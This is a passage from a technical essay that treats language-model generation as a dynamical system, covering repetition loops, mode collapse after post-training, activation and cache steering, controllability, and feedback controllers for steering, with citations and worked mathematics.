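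For ordinary greedy decoding, the number of tokens before the first difference is a better measure, because it doesn't assume smooth growth. Researchers can use it to compare models, prompts or levels of numerical precision, and to estimate how much of an answer they can reproduce exactly.

The choice of state variable doesn't change where runs end up, but it can change whether they count as converging. Two conversations between copies of Claude can differ from the second message onwards and still both end with the copies thanking each other. Their topic labels then converge even though their texts diverge. A claim that a model's trajectories converge is therefore incomplete unless it names the state variable.

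## Which choice explains mode collapse?

Repetition loops occur within a single run, while loss of variety shows up across runs, so a model can have either problem without the other. It might tell every user the same story about a lighthouse keeper without ever repeating a sentence, or it might get stuck on a different sentence in every run. The choice of state matters for explaining loops, because it determines whether any state recurs, but it does little to explain loss of variety, which comes mainly from the way training changes a model's probabilities.

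### Loops between full windows

In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo treats mode collapse as a property of the window chain. The simplest case is an absorbing state, like the end-of-text token in the earlier discussion of stopping. Nardo's example is GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens filled with zeros. The model almost certainly adds another zero, the oldest zero drops out, and the window is the same as before. Because the window holds only the last 2,048 tokens, the model's probabilities are the same after 5,000 zeros as after 3,000.

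A *periodic orbit* is a short cycle of windows. If the window repeats "the dog and" throughout, it begins with "the" at one step, "dog" at the next and "and" at the one after, and then the cycle starts again.

An *absorbing set* is a group of windows that a run can move around in but almost never leaves. Nardo's example is a window full of random 0s and 1s. The model adds either digit with a probability of about one half, so the new window looks as random as the old one. The text never repeats, so a search for repeated passages would find nothing. Nardo still counts this as mode collapse because the output is boring, but concedes that the label is subjective. A list of the powers of two, for instance, is a debatable case.

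These definitions require only that leaving is very unlikely. Under full sampling, all of Nardo's examples are therefore metastable sets.

Nardo's zeros and dogs also depend on a full context window that drops its oldest token, but loops often begin long before the window is full. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with a 1,536-token context window, gave it 50 tokens from Wikipedia, and let it write 200 more by greedy decoding. In one example, it repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" many times, although the whole text was only 250 tokens long.

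### Leaving a loop while the text grows

If the state is the entire text, it never recurs, but we can still ask whether a run will leave a loop. The answer depends on how the chance of leaving changes with each repeat. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the chance that the run leaves after the $n$th repeat, given that it is still in the loop. The chance that it is still there after $N$ repeats is the product of the chances of staying, $1-\varepsilon_n$, from $n = 2$ to $N$.

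If $\varepsilon_n=1/n^2$, most of the factors cancel:

$$\prod_{n=2}^{N}\Big(1-\frac1{n^2}\Big)=\prod_{n=2}^{N}\frac{(n-1)(n+1)}{n\cdot n}=\frac{N+1}{2N}.$$

This approaches 1/2, so half of all runs never leave, even though leaving is possible after every repeat. If $\varepsilon_n=1/n$, the product is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{N-1}{N}=\frac1N,$$

which approaches zero, so the run is certain to leave. But the average wait is infinite, because a few runs stay for an extremely long time. If the chance of leaving is constant, the wait follows a geometric distribution, as it did for the metastable sets discussed earlier.

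| Chance of leaving after the nth repeat | Still looping after 10 repeats | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 1/n | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| always 1/100 | 91% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |

A finite window changes the 1/n² case, because the number of repeats it contains stops growing. For example, a window of 1,000 tokens holds 100 copies of a ten-token phrase. If the chance of leaving depends on the number of copies in the window, that chance stays at 1 in 10,000 per repeat once the window is full. The run will certainly leave, but only after another 100,000 tokens on average. As in the earlier example of a model that follows the majority of its own tokens, the finite window turns a permanent trap into a metastable set.

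### Why repetition encourages repetition

Xu and colleagues measured how the chance of continuing to repeat a sentence changes with each repetition. They took 1,000 sentences each from books, Wikipedia and random strings of words, repeated every sentence 100 times, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its words each time. After a single repetition, more than 90 per cent of the words had become more probable. The probabilities then rose almost steadily before levelling off. They call this *self-reinforcement*. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, the kind that greedy decoding tends to produce.

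If the probabilities of the repeated words level off below one, the chance of leaving the loop at each step becomes roughly constant, and a sampled run will eventually leave. Under greedy decoding, the run stays in the loop as long as the next repeated word is always the most probable.

As with ada's coin flips, the latest token is not enough, because "oranges" is usually more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love". A better summary variable for loops combines the position within the repeated sentence with the number of repeats so far. If the chance of leaving the loop depends only on these two, they are enough to predict how long it will last.

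People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02 per cent of sentences did this. A model can still learn from rare examples that repetition tends to continue. Suppose that one text in 1,000 repeats itself forever, and that in all other texts each repeat has a 0.3 chance of being followed by another. After n repeats, the probability that the text is of the endless sort is

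$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.3^n}.$$

The probability that the text is repetitive is 3.6 per cent after three repeats and 99.4 per cent after ten. The chance of leaving the loop then shrinks by about 70 per cent with every further repeat, which is faster than 1/n², so a run can stay in the loop forever. The relevant variable is a belief about what kind of text this is, like the belief states discussed earlier. Nardo argues that a longer window makes absorbing states harder to leave because it contains more evidence about the text.

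*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in small transformers trained on walks through a simple maze. The walks started at a fixed point, passed through a junction and sometimes went back to the start. When one training walk in 1,000 only went back and forth between the start and the junction, the trained model's probability of going back rose towards one as a loop continued. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

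### Does a long text reduce to its latest token?

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, propose a very different explanation, in which the latest token becomes a sufficient state when the text is long. If the positions that attention averages over are like random draws from a fixed population, the average over many of them settles at an expected value, just as the result of a large opinion poll hardly depends on which people took part. The weights depend on the query of the current token, so the limit does too, but it doesn't depend on the particular tokens that came before. Under the assumptions below, the output of attention approaches

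$$y_t\approx\gamma\,\Theta_V\,\Sigma\,\Theta_K^{\top}\,\Theta_Q\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector. The matrices $\Theta_Q$, $\Theta_K$ and $\Theta_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and γ is a positive number that can vary with the query. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the input vectors, which describes how their components vary together.

Xu and Fang apply this result layer by layer. The last-token activation at the final layer approaches a fixed function of $x_t$, and the average squared error is at most a constant divided by the length of the text. In the limit, generation is therefore a first-order Markov chain over tokens. They attribute repetition to the chain's attracting fixed points and short cycles. If they are right, Kirchner's choice of the latest token as the state would work after all for long texts.

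The proof requires the inputs to be *stationary*, meaning that their statistics don't change along the text, and *ergodic*, meaning that averages over one long text match those of the whole population. Tokens far apart must be nearly independent. The vectors must also be *elliptical*, meaning that their distribution is a stretched version of one that looks the same from every direction. Normal distributions are an example. Xu and Fang assume all this for the vectors entering every layer.

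Real text meets these conditions poorly. A vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, which can't look the same from every direction, so the distribution of token vectors can only be approximately elliptical. Xu and Fang acknowledge that they assume the elliptical shape without deriving it, and that real prompts may not be stationary, especially when a conversation changes speaker. The theorem also requires the standard deviation of the attention scores to be at most one, which limits how sharply attention can focus. At that limit, if the scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring token in a text of 1,000 typically receives only about 1.5 per cent of the attention. A head that copies a buyer's name from the first page of a contract needs to focus far more sharply.

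Exact loops violate the assumptions as well. The theorem requires distant tokens to be nearly independent, but in a text that repeats "the dog and", any token determines every later one. A text that repeats a single token has zero covariance, which the theorem also excludes. The theory could at best describe text that drifts in and out of near-repetition.

A first-order chain can't reproduce the crater example either. In that sentence, "the" comes before "southern" and later before "northern". If the next word depended only on the current one, greedy decoding would choose the same word after "the" both times, and the model would write "the southern edge of the southern edge of". Xu and colleagues also observed that models become more likely to continue a sentence with each repeat, which a first-order chain can't do.

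Xu and Fang's experiments don't address these problems. Xu and Fang fed normally distributed vectors to attention heads with random or hand-set weights, and the outputs approached the predicted values as the inputs grew longer. None of the experiments involved a trained language model or generated text. The result is a theorem about attention in an idealised setting, and so far there is no evidence that it explains the loops of real models.

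### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long trains of thought before they answer, which gives them more chances to loop. Pipis and colleagues tested several on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a larger model from the same family looped in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, but the model whose answers it had learned to imitate looped in only 4 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of the hardest problems and 13 per cent of the easiest.

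Every model has a window, so a general property of windows can't explain these differences. Pipis and colleagues attribute them to errors in the learned probabilities, and their maze shows how such errors could cause a loop. The junction has five exits. In the training walks, the walker takes the correct exit with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell which exit is correct divides the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so under greedy decoding the model returns every time.

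For this argument, the state can be just the current location. The transformer that Pipis and colleagues trained had access to the whole walk, and it sometimes got past the junction. But under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5 per cent of mazes, compared with 20 per cent for picking an exit at random.

In another version of the task, all five exits were equally likely, so finding the right one only required trying them in turn. The model still tended to prefer the same exit on consecutive visits. Copying its earlier moves doesn't fully explain this, because the exit it ranked second, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60 per cent of cases. (These are corrected figures, which Pipis and colleagues published after retraining the maze models to fix a technical error.)

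Raising the temperature mostly stopped the looping but did not correct the errors. When the training walks also explored wrong exits, the model at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, whereas a perfect learner would have taken 25.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model as it enters a loop. They wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, and instructed the models not to skip any steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 per cent of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning mode on looped on 5 per cent. Loops of repeated digits occurred in all kinds of models. Loops of repeated statements were common in many reasoning models but occurred in less than 3 per cent of answers from models without reasoning training. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use. With the same settings,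 no model looped more than 10 per cent of the time on AIME problems.

The loop appeared in the activations before it appeared in the text. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 groups. In a run that ended in a loop, the sequence of groups became periodic while the sentences still differed in wording. At that point, the run was already repeating if the state is the group label, but not if the state is the text.

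Once the wording did repeat, the activations for the same word in successive cycles became almost identical. The complete state was not recurring, because the text was still growing. Attention may explain why this difference had so little effect. In these models, most attention went to the first few tokens and the most recent 128, and the repeated text received more attention as the loop went on. If older text has little influence, filling the recent part of the window with repetition has nearly the same effect as filling all of it. Duan and colleagues observed this attention pattern but didn't alter the attention to test whether it keeps the loop going.

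A detector based on the activations can also predict loops of repeated statements. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 per cent of these loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat, but raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of normal runs. Half of the test runs contained loops, so a larger share of its alarms would be false in practice, where loops are rarer. If only 5 per cent of runs looped, a detector with a 75 per cent detection rate and a 30 per cent false alarm rate would be correct in only about one alarm in nine.

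### Loss of variety and the transition rule

All runs from one prompt start in the same state, whichever complete state we choose. How varied they are depends on the probabilities of the trajectories that begin there, and each trajectory's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. These next-token probabilities make up the transition rule, so if two models receive the same prompt and one gives much more varied answers, their transition rules must differ. *Post-training* changes this rule. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards.

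The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, helped popularise it for language models. It compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with its post-trained relative text-davinci-002. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same evasive answer every time it was asked whether bugs are real, often assigning single tokens probabilities above 99 per cent. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci's choices were fairly even. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsensical before it became more varied.

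janus also edited the answer about bugs halfway through and let the model continue by greedy decoding. It usually returned to nearly the same final sentence, and once to exactly the same one. In this example, different trajectories really do converge, as they would near an attractor, although the answer ends too soon to show whether they would stay together. The random numbers need no attractor, since a single prediction at the first step is enough to explain them.

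*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. Eleven days later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from March 2023, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and reports that this model showed more collapse than OpenAI's RLHF model. The original observations still hold, but they are not evidence about RLHF.

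### Which stage of training reduces variety?

Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so later researchers could compare the stages directly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

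| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence when variety disappears. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct started from a copy of Think that had already lost much of its variety. Instruct then recovered part of that variety.

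*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that found instead that training on examples preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness each drew answers that all meant the same thing. The two results are compatible if the effect of a training stage depends on its data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this, finding that models can be more varied than their target as well as less, and that training on examples can correct both errors.

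When Think wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who compared only the words would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on MBPP, a programming test, and 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

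### Why rewards narrow the distribution

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of a complete answer a, V(a) its reward and τ the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(V(a)/\tau\big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every answer with a positive original probability keeps one, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But a positive probability can be far too small to matter. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. With τ = 1, the better answer's share rises only to 52 per cent. With τ = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

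When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum of KL-regularized training preserves the original model's preference between them. If the original model favours one by nine to one, the optimally trained model does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, the optimum is a concentrated distribution, so even perfect training would produce one.

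Human preferences can narrow the distribution further. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who rate answers tend to favour familiar text. If this tendency adds $\alpha\log\pi_0(a)$ to the reward, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the best distribution becomes proportional to $\pi_0(a)^{1+\alpha/\tau}$. With $\alpha/\tau = 10$, a 60 to 40 split between two answers under $\pi_0$ becomes about 99 to 1.

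Several remedies change the training. GX-Chen et al. modify the rewards so that the best distribution covers all the good answers, and report that this improves both variety and performance. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes others, including DivPO, which favours rare but good answers when selecting training data.

Zhang and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the prompt, asking the model for several possible answers and the probability of each. Karouzos and colleagues, however, conclude that nothing done after training can solve the problem by itself. They base this on an experiment in which making the Think models answer without reasoning first restored almost no variety. That experiment rules out only one change to how a model is used. A request for five different stories puts the model in a different starting state from a request for one,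 and its probabilities there may be less concentrated.

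## What does steering change: the state, the input or the rule of motion?

Someone can change a ball's path by throwing it differently, hitting it once in flight, or blowing a fan at it the whole way. The throw sets the initial state, the hit is an input at one moment, and the fan changes the rule of motion. People steer language models in all three ways, and how long the effect lasts depends on which they use.

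### Four interventions as equations

A prompt $u$ sets the initial window, $s_0=u$. A message $m$ that the user adds later is an input that changes the window from $s_t$ to $\Pi_K(s_t\circ m)$. Both change the text but not the transition rule.

*Activation steering* adds a vector v to the residual stream during the forward pass. A common way to find v is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as cheerful and neutral ones, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. Most methods then add v at every token. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered activation at position i of one chosen layer as

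$$\tilde r_i=F(\tilde r_{<i},w_i)+\lambda v,$$

where F is the model's ordinary computation, $w_i$ is the token and λ is the strength. This changes the transition rule, because the same window now leads to different probabilities at every step.

An engineer can also edit the key-value cache once, before the model starts its answer, and then let it run normally. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, call this *cache steering*. At each layer, they change the stored key and value of the prompt's last token:

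$$K^*=K+c_kS_k,\qquad V^*=V+c_vS_v.$$

The vectors $S_k$ and $S_v$ are again average differences between two sets of prompts, and $c_k$ and $c_v$ set the steering strength. Steering changes the state once and leaves the transition rule the same.

| Intervention | What it changes | What remains after it stops | What remains after re-encoding with the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the initial state | the prompt, while it is in the window, and the text written since | the same |
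| Message inserted midway | the input at one moment | the message, while it is in the window, and the text written since | the same |
| Vector added at every step | the transition rule | the text, and cache entries computed with the vector | only the text |
| One edit to the cache | the state, once | the text, the edited entries, and later entries influenced by them | only the text |

To reproduce a steered cache, the program has to re-encode the text and add the vector at the same positions and with the same strength as before. If the vector was active only during the answer, the program also needs the position where the prompt ended.

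The difference between changing the state and changing the rule matters most in long runs. Under full sampling, the window chain has the same stationary distribution whatever the prompt. A steering vector applied at every step changes the rule, which generally changes this distribution. In the two-token language from earlier sections, a text that begins with 11 has a 50 per cent chance of continuing with a 1. By the tenth new token, the chance of a 1 is 33 per cent, close to its long-run value of 31.8 per cent. Tripling the odds of a 1 at every step, by adding 1.1 to its logit, raises the long-run share of 1s to 70.8 per cent for as long as the intervention continues.

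The classification depends on which variables the state includes. If the ball's state includes the strength of the fan, switching the fan on changes the state and not the rule. We can likewise add the steering vector to the model's state as a variable that stays constant. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a steering strength that decays as the answer gets longer. The transition rule then differs from step to step, unless the state includes the step number. If the state is the window alone, editing the cache doesn't change it, so the window no longer passes the test for a state.

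### How a brief intervention can last

Belitsky and colleagues used cache steering to make models reason step by step. They built their vectors from pairs of prompts with the same worked examples, one including the reasoning and the other only the final answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, editing the cache once raised accuracy from 40.4 to 44.95 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 66.2 to 73.6 per cent on a selection of mathematics problems. The instruction "Let's think step by step" worked equally well on GPQA but lowered the mathematics score to 62.7 per cent.

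The results for smaller models were mixed. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, five of the six models did slightly worse with cache steering than without it when they sampled their answers. The edit reliably made answers longer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wrote 297 tokens on average instead of 156. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering, compared with about 15 for activation steering at every step.

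Activation steering can also stop after one or a few tokens. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added a vector at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks, including politeness and the format of answers to mathematics problems. These short interventions often had much of the effect of steering at every token and reduced the model's accuracy less. They influenced the format of the final answer even though the model wrote it after a stretch of reasoning.

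Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect reached the final answer through the altered cache entries or through the text written under their influence. Re-encoding the text just after the steering stops would separate the two, because it removes the altered entries and keeps the words. In one of their examples, the steered model began its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The word alone might have been enough to produce the refusal, since a refusal usually follows "Sorry". The formatting tasks would be a better test. If the reasoning contains no hint of whether the final answer will be boxed, an effect on the box must have travelled through the cache.

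Zhu and Zhu also prove that a vector can sometimes have the same effect as a prompt. Adding a token to the prompt gives later positions one more key and value to attend to. Under certain conditions, changing the key and value of an existing token has exactly the same effect on the output of an attention head. The proof covers one head at one layer and holds all other activations fixed. The same vector also works for some other queries, and for the rest, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the queries where it works. In OLMo 3 7B, the match generally became less accurate as the prompt got longer.

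### What does it mean to reach a state?

Control theorists ask which states an input can bring about. A state is *reachable* from a starting point if some input leads there, and a system is *controllable* if every state is reachable from every other. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, were among the first to apply these ideas to language models. Their state is the window, and the user and the model take turns adding a token. With $f$ for the model's choice, u for the user's and C for the window's length, one round is

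$$x_{C-1}(k+1)=f(x(k)),\qquad x_C(k+1)=u(k),$$

while the older tokens move up and the two oldest drop out.

If the states are windows, reachability alone is too weak a condition, because full sampling can lead from any full window to any other, though usually with negligible probability. Soatto and colleagues therefore require the model to reach the target almost certainly. They also replace individual sentences with *meanings*, which they define as groups of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. A user who wants the model to agree to something can then accept "yes", "certainly" or "of course".

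They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings. They base this partly on a postulate that the model's map between meanings is almost always invertible. Their theorem about tokens applies only if, with all other tokens fixed, every choice of one particular token leads to a different next token. Real models don't meet this condition, since "the" is often the most probable word after both "of" and "in". The condition is sufficient for controllability but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be controllable.

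Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how often a short prompt can make a model produce a chosen token. They call a model *k–ε controllable* on a collection of texts and target outputs if prompts of at most k tokens can produce all but a fraction ε of the targets. For each of a set of Wikipedia passages, they searched for a prompt that, placed in front of the passage, made the target token the most probable continuation. In Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B, they found a prompt of up to ten tokens at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the passage's actual next token, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 most likely tokens. These percentages are lower limits, because a search can miss a prompt that works. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

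But control over one token doesn't give control over a long text. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to a single continuation, so there can't be more reachable continuations than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of up to ten tokens and about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. From a given passage, such prompts can reach at most about one in $10^{47}$ of those texts. Most of the unreachable texts are gibberish, but this limit is another reason to specify the set of targets in a claim about controllability.

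Pakniyat criticises Bhargava and colleagues for treating the control input as a continuation at one stage and as a changed initial condition at another. Their transition rule adds the user's tokens to the end of the text, but in their experiments the prompt comes before the passage they call the initial state. Bhargava and colleagues do mention both arrangements and call the order a design decision.

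If the state is text, one can repair the inconsistency by starting from an empty window and treating the prompt and the passage as successive inputs. If the state is the cache, the order matters more. Adding a token at the end leaves all earlier cache entries unchanged, as Pakniyat's proof shows, but adding one at the beginning can change the entries of every token after it. The program then has to recompute the cache, so inserting a prompt before existing text replaces most of the state.

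### Can any text produce steered activations?

When the states are activations, steering can reach states that prompting can't. A context window allows only finitely many texts, so prompting can produce only finitely many activations at each layer. A steering vector can take a continuous range of values, and almost all of them produce activations that no text can.

Mishra and colleagues prove this by extending the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. They apply the same argument to the distance between a steered activation and one that some text produces. This distance depends on the weights and the steering vector, and if both are chosen at random, it is nonzero with probability 1.

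They prove the same for vectors calculated from two sets of prompts and for vectors designed to force a match. A designed vector can force a match at one position, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

They also tried to recover a text from steered activations in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but it found no match for even the first token when the activations were steered. The researchers then chose, at each position, the token whose ordinary activation was nearest to the steered one. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and the models always gave their unsteered answers to the reconstructed prompts, so converting the steered state into its nearest text had erased the steering.

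The theorem rules out only exact equality between prompted and steered activations, and it assumes that activations are real-valued. A prompt could still produce activations close to the steered ones, a possibility Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. Different activations can also lead to the same text, so their claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour goes further than the theorem.

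Writing to the cache can produce a state that a prompt could also produce. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes saving the cache entries for a text and loading them later in place of the text. In a test of 200 questions that require combining facts, Qwen3-8B answered 84.0 per cent correctly after reading everything in one forward pass. It scored 84.5 per cent with cache entries that had the correct positions, but only 78.0 per cent when the program joined separately built caches without correcting their positions. Loading cache entries can therefore replace a prompt, provided the program builds them as if the model had read the text in order.

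### Do prompts and vectors shift the same belief?

An unreachable activation may still affect behaviour in much the same way as a prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both change the model's belief about which persona it should adopt. Let p be the probability of an answer that fits the persona, N the number of example answers in the prompt, and m the strength of the steering vector. Their formula is

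$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant b represents the belief before any examples or steering. A steering vector shifts that starting belief by a fixed amount, and the examples add evidence to it. Because the exponent is less than one, each further example counts for less.

The formula predicts how many examples are needed to make the persona more likely than not. If a = 2, b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, then without steering the left-hand side reaches zero when $\sqrt N=5$, which takes 25 examples. With a steering vector of strength 1, it takes nine.

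Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples. For five personas, including one that believes life has no meaning, they asked the model whether it would make various statements and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at the crossover point.

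The rule breaks down when the vector is very large, possibly because it pushes the activations out of the region where the belief is linear. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula describes only average probabilities for a single yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't show whether a prompted model and a steered one would write similar essays.

Mishra and colleagues object that prompting and steering aren't equivalent, because there may be no set of examples that produces the steered activations. The two findings are compatible if the belief is a summary variable and not the full state. Two runs can have the same log odds for a persona and differ in everything else. The formula may then correctly predict when the model will adopt the persona, but not how fluent the text will be or what the model will do after the user changes the subject.

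A prompt has practical advantages even when a vector has the same effect on the belief. Anyone can read it, and its effect survives re-encoding. An engineer can adjust a vector more finely, for example by increasing its strength by 1 per cent, and can apply it to a single layer. But a vector provides no text that explains why the steered model answers as it does.

### Steering with feedback

A fixed vector steers the model just as strongly when the model is already doing what the engineer wants. A *feedback controller* measures how far a system is from its target and adjusts its input accordingly, as a thermostat does with heat.

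The simplest kind, a *proportional controller*, makes the correction proportional to the present error. It usually stops short of the target. Suppose that it is 10 degrees outside, that the target is 20, and that a heater warms a room by 4 degrees for every degree below the target. The temperature x settles where

$$x=10+4(20-x),$$

which is at 18 degrees. At 20 degrees the heater would be off, and the room would cool again. An *integral* term fixes this by adding up past errors, so the heating keeps increasing until the gap is gone. It can also overshoot the target, and a *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, reduces the overshoot.

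Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several common steering methods work like proportional controllers from layer to layer. They add integral and derivative terms. In a randomly initialised 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5-3B, the proportional term alone left some error. Adding the integral term brought the error close to zero, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. But this feedback runs across layers, and its error is the difference between average activations for two sets of example prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the answer in progress is drifting away from the target.

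Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use feedback from one generation step to the next. Their controller, CLABS, keeps the strength of the vector fixed and decides at which tokens to add it. It first measures how far the current activation points in the desired direction. This gives a single number, $\hat s_t$, which it compares with a target $s^*$. It also keeps a running average of the error and sets the probability of steering at the current token:

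$$e_t=s^*-\hat s_t,\qquad \bar e_t=(1-\beta)\bar e_{t-1}+\beta e_t,\qquad p_t=p_0+\kappa_p e_t+\kappa_i\bar e_t.$$

The controller limits $p_t$ to between 0 and 1. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set how strongly it responds to the present error and to the running average of errors, and a smaller β gives older errors more weight in that average. A lasting drift therefore leads to more steering than a brief dip. The running average is also part of the state, because two runs with the same cache but different averages have different chances of being steered next.

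Feedback can become unstable if the corrections are too strong, like a driver who turns the wheel too far each way. To find safe settings, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the measured number follows a linear rule,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\rho\hat s_t+(1-\rho)s_0+g\,m_t+\text{noise},$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steers at step t and 0 otherwise. The constant ρ is the share of the present value that carries over to the next token, g is the effect of steering once, and $s_0$ is the value without steering. As long as $p_t$ stays between its limits, the average error settles down if

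$$0\le \rho-g\kappa_p<1\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le g\kappa_i<\frac{(2-\beta)(1+\rho-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}.$$

The running average gives older errors less weight, so it shrinks the remaining gap without closing it. The guarantee holds for the linear rule, which approximates one summary variable, and doesn't extend to the model's full state.

In experiments with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, CLABS steered about half of the tokens and produced 89 to 92 per cent of the shift towards fear or sadness that came from steering every token. Eshraghi and colleagues then checked for side effects by steering Gemma away from toxic language while it followed ordinary instructions. As a rough measure of fluency, they used *perplexity*, which is lower for more predictable text. Two judge models also compared each answer with the unsteered one.

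| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Judges preferred it to the unsteered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 23.0 | – |
| Every token | all | 41.2 | 43% and 45% |
| Random tokens | about half | 30.2 | 50% and 52% |
| Tokens with the largest present error | about half | 24.5 | 57% and 56% |
| CLABS | about half | 23.9 | 56% and 56% |

A method without memory did about as well as CLABS, so choosing the right tokens mattered much more here than remembering past errors. Eshraghi and colleagues report that memory helped most when the method could steer only a few tokens.

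Other controllers also limit the size of the intervention. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a linear approximation, $z_{k+1}=A_kz_k+B_ku_k$, where z is the activation and u is the intervention. It chooses the interventions that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared intervention sizes. But even a small intervention can do harm in a sensitive direction. A controller that measures only how sad a text is can't detect that the grammar is getting worse, so an engineer has to monitor fluency and accuracy separately.

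## What is the state over a long run with tools and memory?

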